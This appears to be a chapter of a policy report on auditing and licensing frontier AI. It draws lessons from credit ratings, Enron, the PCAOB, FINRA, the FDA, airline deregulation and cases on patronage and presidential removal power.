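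### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Investors used to buy credit ratings in printed manuals. In the 1970s, the rating agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Many pension funds can hold only bonds with a good rating, so borrowers had another reason to want one.

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, called the agency "a Triple-A factory". He noted that it had given its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 alone, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). In its final report of January 2011, the commission found that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities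 it rated triple-A in 2006.

A Senate subcommittee published its own report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, that April. It describes a day in January 2008 when Standard & Poor's downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 8,200 mortgage-related securities. The subcommittee called inaccurate triple-A ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", as HousingWire reported.

These figures show that the ratings were wrong, but not that the fees were the cause. The agencies had little data on what happens when house prices fall nationwide, and banks that bought the securities with their own money made the same mistake. But former Moody's analysts told the inquiry that the agency's pursuit of market share was to blame.

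Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons that help separate these explanations. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that staff who monitored existing ratings at one agency judged complex securities more accurately than staff who dealt with new business. Both groups worked for the same company, so a shared lack of data can't explain the gap. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

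Where a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less well, although many policymakers had hoped competition would improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found this by comparing industries, since Fitch grew much faster in some than in others. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a good one, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high.

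Becker and Milbourn suggest that a credit rating agency protects its reputation because it expects large future profits, and that competition reduces those profits. Borrowers with more agencies to choose from can also shop for the best rating.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different correction for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Research on the ratings of governments is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the established agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after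 another competitor, DBRS, did. It also suggests that pressure from regulators weakens the temptation to inflate ratings.

The evidence against competition is therefore weaker than it looks from Becker and Milbourn's numbers. But it gives little support to Fathom's hope that competing examiners will improve AI audits, unless the government can tell good audits from bad ones.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did little to change who pays for credit ratings (Insurance Journal, 2011). The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank credit rating agencies by accuracy.

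### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting it had overstated several years of profits.

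The fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose them. But Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the career of the partner in charge depended on it. A large audit firm can therefore be financially independent of a client while the people who do the work are not. Andersen's valuable reputation didn't protect investors either. The firm collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later.

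Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to audit clients. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

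The prospect of inspection seems to improve audits, even when clients choose their auditors. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms. In a 2016 study, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux used this difference to compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refused inspection may differ in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat.

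Such checks work only if auditors can't predict them. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, which had done badly in recent inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the oversight board. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and former colleagues at the board leaked later lists. KPMG staff reviewed the files for some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in 2017 and paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. An AI developer that learned which tests an examiner would run could similarly prepare a model for them.

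Critics say the board is expensive and duplicates the SEC's work. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In January 2026 the SEC replaced most of the board, chose a former partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young to lead it, and cut its budget by about 9%. The SEC could do this even though the board is funded by compulsory fees and doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress, because the SEC still approves its budget.

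### Regulators that live on fees

A regulator funded by fees does not need to win clients as an auditor does, because firms must pay it and cannot switch to another. The industry can still act as a group to influence how much funding the regulator gets and what it must do in return.

FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers, collected $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from its members in 2024, according to *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches. The post uses FINRA's enforcement record to argue against industry funding. It cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that only 18 investment bankers had been sanctioned, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering.

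The count may be low because the bankers broke few rules or because FINRA left these cases to the SEC. FINRA mainly oversees brokers who sell to the public, and its record there is also mixed. In 2019 the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as other advisers to commit misconduct. FINRA had let many of these offenders keep working, but it had also published the records that made the study possible.

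Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws Congress passed. They quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. A similar body for AI would start without comparable laws to enforce.

Drug companies help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress allowed the agency to charge fees for reviewing drugs in 1992, and in exchange the FDA promised to work to deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so a single company can't buy leniency with it. But Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

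Those goals made reviews faster. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six. Fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs that year.

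A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study had few other drugs to compare them with. Carpenter and his colleagues then revised their analysis and still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

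In the study, drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it. Hurried reviews are a plausible cause, though the study includes no direct observations of the reviewers' work. If the cause were instead that risky drugs take longer to review and so get pushed up against the deadline, drugs approved after it should have had at least as many problems.

Faster reviews also help patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. On those figures, the public gained overall even if some approvals were rushed, so it is hard to call the fee system capture. An underfunded regulator that takes three years to reach a decision can also do a lot of harm.

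### Who pays to examine frontier models

Most outside examiners of frontier models don't yet depend on audit fees. Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes. METR relies on donations and says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. Other evaluators are businesses, such as Irregular, a security company that raised $80 million in 2025 and sells tests of models to leading developers.

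New laws, starting with the one in Illinois, would make it much more common for AI companies to pay their own auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start designating independent organisations to verify AI risks. They also describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. The draft would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, similar to the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

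The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial ties and result-based pay would not remove an auditor's incentive to please a client in order to be rehired. Auditors in Gujarat had this incentive whether or not they owned shares in the factories they audited.

AI auditors will also have very few clients. Probably fewer than ten companies in the world meet the bill's thresholds for very large developers, and several examiners may compete for them.

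Suppose an auditor has three such clients, each paying $10 million a year. It spends $18 million a year on specialists and computing equipment, however many clients it has, and another $3 million on each client. Its revenue is $30 million and its costs are $27 million, so it makes a profit of $3 million. If one client leaves, revenue falls to $20 million and costs to $24 million, so the auditor loses $4 million a year. Unless it replaces the client or lays off some of its specialists, it will have to close.

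The government could also close it by revoking its licence after a dishonest report. Let p be the increase in the chance of losing the client if the auditor reports a serious fault, and L the cost of that loss. Let q be the chance that the government discovers a fault the auditor has hidden, and V the value of the whole business. Honesty pays only if

q × V > p × L.

Losing one client would hurt this auditor as much as losing its licence (L = V), because either would ruin the firm. If a critical report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, the auditor gains from reporting honestly only if the government would discover more than 30% of hidden faults.

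Now suppose the auditor has 30 clients paying $1 million each, with the same total costs. It spends $0.3 million of those costs specifically on each client, so losing one reduces its annual profit by $0.7 million, or 23%. Honesty is then more profitable if the government would discover more than about 7% of hidden faults.

These numbers are invented, and the real threat of dismissal could be weaker. A developer can't easily dismiss its auditor if no other licensed examiner has the staff to take over. Dismissal would also look suspicious if it followed a critical report that the government had already read. American listed companies must tell investors when they change auditors and disclose recent disagreements with the old one, which makes it harder to drop an auditor quietly. A big accounting firm with thousands of other clients could withstand losing a developer, but the partner responsible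 for that developer might depend on it as much as Andersen's partner in Houston depended on Enron.

### If the industry did not pay

Demis Hassabis defends industry funding on practical grounds. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that money for his proposed Standards Body "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Few readers of a published safety report will pay for it, because each can read it for free if others pay. Donors can cover some of the cost, but they may lose interest, and some donors to AI evaluators also hold shares in the AI companies. A legislature can cut public funding at any time.

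Another argument for charging developers is fairness. If they create the risk and make the profit, they should pay for the checks, just as drug companies pay for the review of their drugs. They can afford it. Tech Trenches puts the planned capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026, mostly for AI. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $725 million, more than seven times the $100 million a year that the draft bill of June 2026 offered the American testing center.

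These arguments justify making developers pay, but not letting them choose the examiner. The two usually go together, and in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. But a compulsory levy on developers could fund examiners appointed by someone else, much as listed companies fund the board that inspects their auditors. Developers could still lobby over the size of the levy, as drug companies bargain with the FDA, but a developer could no longer punish an examiner by switching to another.

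Tech Trenches would go further and use only public money, with the government employing the engineers who test models. This would remove the industry's financial leverage but give more leverage to the politicians who set the budget.

The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would divide the costs by purpose. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers would help pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. This division makes sense because a biased standard would affect every later test. Developers could still exert some influence by paying generously for tools that measure the risks they don't mind discussing and leaving other risks without a cheap test.

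## Licensing as a barrier to new competitors

A large developer can easily afford audits and tests that a smaller rival may not be able to. Suppose a licensing law costs every developer $20 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The law may put the smaller company out of business even if the licensing body is honest and the larger company never lobbied for the law.

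Slow approval also hurts newcomers more than established developers. A start-up that has $120 million and spends $10 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month review, before it had sold anything. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

Safety standards can favour incumbents because officials tend to base them on what the leading firms already do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted" practices, including those of the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a blueprint on OpenAI's website for federal rules because the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that don't exist yet. If Congress required such audits, examiners would probably borrow the leading developers'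 methods. A newcomer with a different way of making models safe would then have to persuade examiners who had never seen it that it works.

If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the company with $100 million pays nothing and gains a small cost advantage over the leader. The burden as a share of revenue is then heaviest for a company just above the threshold. It equals the compliance cost divided by the threshold, which is $20 million / $500 million, or 4%. A threshold of $5 billion would reduce it to 0.4%. But nobody has to check the exempt companies' models, and a growing company has a reason to stay just under the threshold.

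Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave small firms little relief from its requirements. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the law drove about a third of the apps off Google's app store and halved the launch of new ones. Compliance costs can't explain the whole decline, because some of it came from the law's limits on using personal data.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

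Congress began licensing airlines in 1938 to protect a young industry from what it considered ruinous competition. The licensing body, renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1940, decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and controlled their fares. Airlines already flying in 1938 got licences almost automatically. Anyone else had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and the airlines already on the route could argue against it.

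In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson writes that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (an airline that flew the main long-distance routes). A Senate subcommittee likewise found that the board granted none of the 79 applications from would-be entrants between 1950 and 1974. Mergers reduced the number of domestic trunk carriers from 15 at the end of the Second World War to ten by 1978, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*. The industry grew by 12.7% a year for most of that time. The board did license smaller airlines for local routes after the war, so it didn't shut out newcomers completely.

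The board could often keep an airline out by delaying its application. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly between New York and California at low fares. The board did not act on the application for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

The board didn't control airlines that flew only within one state, so their fares help show how much its rules raised prices elsewhere. In the mid-1970s a passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. California's good weather and busy routes explain some of the difference, but flights within Texas were cheap too. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) estimated that the board raised fares by as much as 50% to 100%. The airlines kept surprisingly little of this money because, unable to compete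 on price, they spent it on better meals and on more flights with more empty seats.

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that publicised these fares. Two years later President Carter made Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted airlines to compete, chairman of the board. Kahn let airlines offer deep discounts and enter new routes, and he asked Congress to take away his own agency's powers. Most big airlines objected, though United, the largest, supported reform. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the start of 1985. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travellers, in 1977 prices.

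Carpenter and Moss think airline licensing is more likely to have been capture than most cases are. If it was, capture that keeps out competitors can be reversed. But reversing it took 40 years, and the reformers could point to cheap flights in California and Texas. If every American AI developer needed the same federal licence, reformers could compare them only with foreign companies.

The board is an imperfect guide to AI because it judged whether the market had room for another airline. The FAA had been responsible for aircraft safety since 1958, and Congress kept it in that role. New airlines still needed a safety certificate after 1978, and dozens started flying. A safety licence therefore need not keep new competitors out, as long as the body that grants it can't turn down an applicant to protect the incumbents' business.

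### Licensed occupations

Economists can measure the effects of occupational licensing better, because they can compare people doing the same job in states that require a licence and states that don't. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated that a licensing requirement raises wages by about 15% and reduces employment in the occupation by about 29%. In 2019, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17% to 27%.

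The effect on quality is less clear. A 2015 White House report concluded that most research had found no improvement in quality or safety. However, Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licensed workers more, enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices. In a study of 1900 to 1940, D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that American midwife licensing laws reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

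Mistakes in midwifery can kill, and customers can't easily judge a midwife's competence beforehand. Both facts favour licensing. People who expect catastrophic risks from frontier models think both also apply to AI, while those who don't expect such risks think licensing would reduce competition and bring little benefit.

### The case for licensing AI

AI licensing became a prominent proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. A week later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits. Under these proposals, a start-up would have needed a licence as soon as it became a serious rival to OpenAI.

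Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His company moved back towards binding rules in September 2026. The commentary site Amuse on X quotes the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that a federal framework should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Altman has also praised Demis Hassabis's proposed Standards Body, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, although the body's tests could eventually become the kind of compulsory approval that Altman had called disastrous 14 months earlier.

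*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, made a more detailed case in July 2023. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that capabilities spread quickly. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may therefore act too late. The paper recommended safety standards and reporting duties, and treated licensing as one way to enforce them.

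Anderljung has since taken a more gradual approach. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote, recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. He then helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under a law that doesn't require a licence before release. Neither reverses his earlier position, since the 2023 paper presented licensing as an option.

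The case for acting before release depends on harm that nobody can undo. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that insurance and liability assume a company can pay for harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. Erickson points out that liability is easier on small firms because it grows with what a product does, while audits are a fixed cost. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different risks, since a start-up can insure against giving one customer bad advice but not against helping to cause an epidemic.

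### The case against

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so a regulator would have to police more and more developers. Licensing would also concentrate the market, and a flaw in one of a few dominant models would affect many users at once. They developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which favours defences that work no matter who has the model, such as better cybersecurity, over limits on who can build one.

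In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow of Fathom, objects to a central regulator but wants oversight. He proposes a voluntary scheme, much like California's SB 813, in which competing private bodies certify developers. He also warns that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will gradually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

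Some arithmetic supports that warning. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halves, so does the cost of reaching the threshold. More efficient methods cause the opposite problem. Ball estimates that they improve by around 400% a year, which would let a developer match today's 10²⁶-operation model next year with about a fifth of the computing and stay under the threshold.

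Ball advised the Trump administration after publishing the paper, and he has since criticised licensing without a law. In early 2026 the White House, which had no specific authority to block a release, asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A company can't budget for improvised rules, and an unknown start-up would find it harder than Anthropic to negotiate an exception.

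Developers who publish their models have made the competition argument most forcefully. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Both had an interest in saying so, since Meta gave its models away while its rivals sold theirs. Meta is larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could afford any plausible licence.

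The word "cartel" entered the debate after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies wanted to "form a cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made the same charge and added that heavy regulation would destroy new companies before they could grow.

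A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices or restrict output, so a joint limit on development could fairly be called one. Licensing fits the description less well, because a public authority can license companies without any agreement among them. Erickson combines the two when he warns that Anthropic would pass a federal approval process based on model size while start-ups would not. Whether start-ups would be shut out depends on where Congress sets the threshold.

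### Which firms the bills cover

The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

The bill as introduced uses totals over 36 months instead. A company that just qualifies as "very large" would have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so a $20 million annual cost would be 1.2% of its revenue. At the bottom of the "large" tier, revenue could be as low as $17 million a year, less than the $20 million cost. But such a company would have spent at least $333 million a year on AI, and $20 million is 6% of that. Its actual costs should be lower, because only very large developers need a licensed examiner.

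These thresholds may even be too generous to newcomers. The LessWrong post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* notes that a revenue test misses Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. The spending test in the later text doesn't fix this, because a developer has to meet both tests to count as large.

According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe releases but would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters identified as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is riskier for small firms. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the bill would require federal testing of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It would cover a start-up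 that rented enough computing for a single training run of that size.

Most of these bills would therefore leave start-ups alone but put firms trying to catch up with the leaders at risk. Amuse on X worries that these firms would wait months for one of a few licensed examiners, and suggests that Congress publish waiting times and let developers carry evidence from one examiner to another. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office review the examiner market every year. Delays would also do less harm under this bill than under a true licence, because developers don't need an examiner's approval to release a model.

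### What large developers have asked for

Large developers have mostly lobbied against strict rules, which is evidence against the idea that they want regulation as a barrier to competitors. *Time* reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

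Anthropic is the main exception. After the bill's author accepted some of the company's amendments to SB 1047, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei also publicly opposed the ten-year ban. Anthropic's behaviour fits the barrier theory better than its rivals' behaviour does, but it also fits a sincere belief that the technology is dangerous.

By September 2026 the large developers were more willing to accept some rules. OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X, and Rep. Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers supported disclosure and outside audits. But the bill would also override stricter state laws, so a company could support it to face weaker rules overall. Lehane asked for rules aimed at a handful of laboratories, not the low thresholds that a developer would request if it wanted to burden smaller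 rivals.

Large firms can also want regulation because it reassures customers. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile commentary, compares AI developers to the big Chicago meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because European countries were restricting American meat over health concerns. In 1906 the packers also persuaded Congress to keep taxpayers paying for inspection while extending the rules to smaller competitors.

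The evidence up to 2025 is stronger for attempts at corrosive capture than for attempts to create an entry barrier. It doesn't rule out that companies also wanted a barrier, because a company may fight rules that restrict it and still welcome one that hurts its rivals more.

### Models that anyone can copy

Licensing works best when a product stays with the company that made it, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. Ball notes that users can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor how they use it. If the government later withdrew the developer's licence, the downloaded copies would keep working.

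A regulator therefore has to act before publication. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to Congress.wiki, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system. If approval requires safeguards to survive after release, few open developers could qualify, and the licence would in effect ban open frontier models. Meta and other open developers would lose a way of competing, and so would small companies that build products on published models because they can't afford to train their own.

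Those small companies might also face duties. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training as well as any later fine-tuning. On one reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a large published model would become a frontier developer because the original training counts toward its total. It would still have lighter duties than a large frontier developer.

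Exempting open models would avoid these problems but leave a gap in the law. Erickson says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a licence covering only closed models would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by roughly that long. The delay could still be useful. Ball argues that examining frontier models gives governments a preview of what many more people will soon have, and four months might be enough to fix some of the software flaws that a new model can exploit.

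An American licence also can't stop developers in other countries from releasing models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and people around the world downloaded them within days. Congress could forbid American companies to host such models, but it couldn't erase the copies people already have. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to consider banning models produced in China. There are security arguments for a ban, but it would also protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors.

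## Political appointments, dismissals and favouritism

A licensing body that keeps out new competitors usually does so to benefit established firms, but the politicians in charge of it can also use it for patronage. They also have a legitimate reason to control it, because voters can hold a regulator accountable only by voting out the politicians who appoint it.

### How politicians control a regulator

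The most effective way for a president to control an agency is to choose its head, since an official who already agrees with the president doesn't need instructions. In the United States, the president nominates the heads of federal agencies and the Senate confirms them. A president can also weaken a commission by leaving it short of members. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the board with too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

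A dismissal also influences the officials who keep their jobs. If a president fires one commissioner over an unwelcome decision, the others can infer that they might be fired for the same reason. Budget cuts attract less attention than dismissals. A legislature that wants fewer inspections can fund fewer inspectors without changing the safety rules.

Politicians can also review an agency's rules before it issues them. Since 1981 a White House office has reviewed major rules from agencies under the president's direct control. Independent commissions were exempt until February 2025, when Trump ordered them to submit their significant rules for review. The order also required their staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law.

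Private pressure is the hardest method to detect. In April 1971 President Nixon telephoned the deputy attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. Nixon withdrew the order two days later, after the attorney general warned him of the political risk. The public did not learn of the call for more than two years.

### What patronage costs

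In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), the economist Guo Xu measured the harm patronage did in the British Empire by following the governors of about 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies could appoint them more or less as he liked. Xu counted a governor as connected if, for example, he and the secretary were related or had gone to the same elite school. Secretaries changed with British politics, so a governor could gain or lose a connection through nothing he had done. Xu could therefore compare the same governor when he was connected and when he was not.

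Governors connected to the secretary in charge got colonies that paid about 10% more. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. The gaps in pay and performance both disappeared after the government abolished patronage appointments. A governor's talent doesn't change when a new secretary takes office, so the most likely explanation is that connected governors had less reason to work hard.

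Patronage can also put less able people into public jobs. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso studied Brazilian local government from 1997 to 2014. Using employment records matched to lists of candidates and campaign donors, they compared supporters of parties that narrowly won the mayor's office with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Supporters of the winning party were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to hold a public job, an increase of nearly half, and the politically connected recruits were less qualified on average.

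David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared about 600 federal programmes that the White House budget office had graded out of 100 under George W. Bush. Programmes run by political appointees scored roughly five points lower than those run by career officials. The appointees had more education and more business experience, but neither was associated with higher scores. Higher scores were associated with experience in the same bureau and longer time in the post, and career officials had more of both.

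The president's own staff graded the programmes, so a bias against his appointees is unlikely. However, presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, and Lewis had no natural experiment, such as a close election, to help rule that out.

These studies aren't about safety regulators, and they don't show whether political officials favour loyal companies, though a study of American tariffs comes closer to showing that. After Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could ask the US Trade Representative for exemptions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and colleagues examined 7,015 applications, of which about 15% succeeded. Companies that had given more money to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given more to Democrats were less likely. Companies that donate may also have better lobbyists,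 which could explain the first result but wouldn't easily explain why companies that gave more to Democrats did worse.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years American law limited the president's power to dismiss some regulators. The president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, without citing any of these grounds. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the restriction because it thought the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Dozens of other agencies gained similar protections.

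In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it for him.

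The main exception is the Federal Reserve. On the same day, the Court sided in *Trump v. Cook* with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), interprets the ruling as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

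The Court also left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts outside the judicial branch, such as the Tax Court. It did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under an agency head, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning may also affect ordinary civil servants. This could matter for AI because the people who test models for the government are mostly staff well below the agency head.

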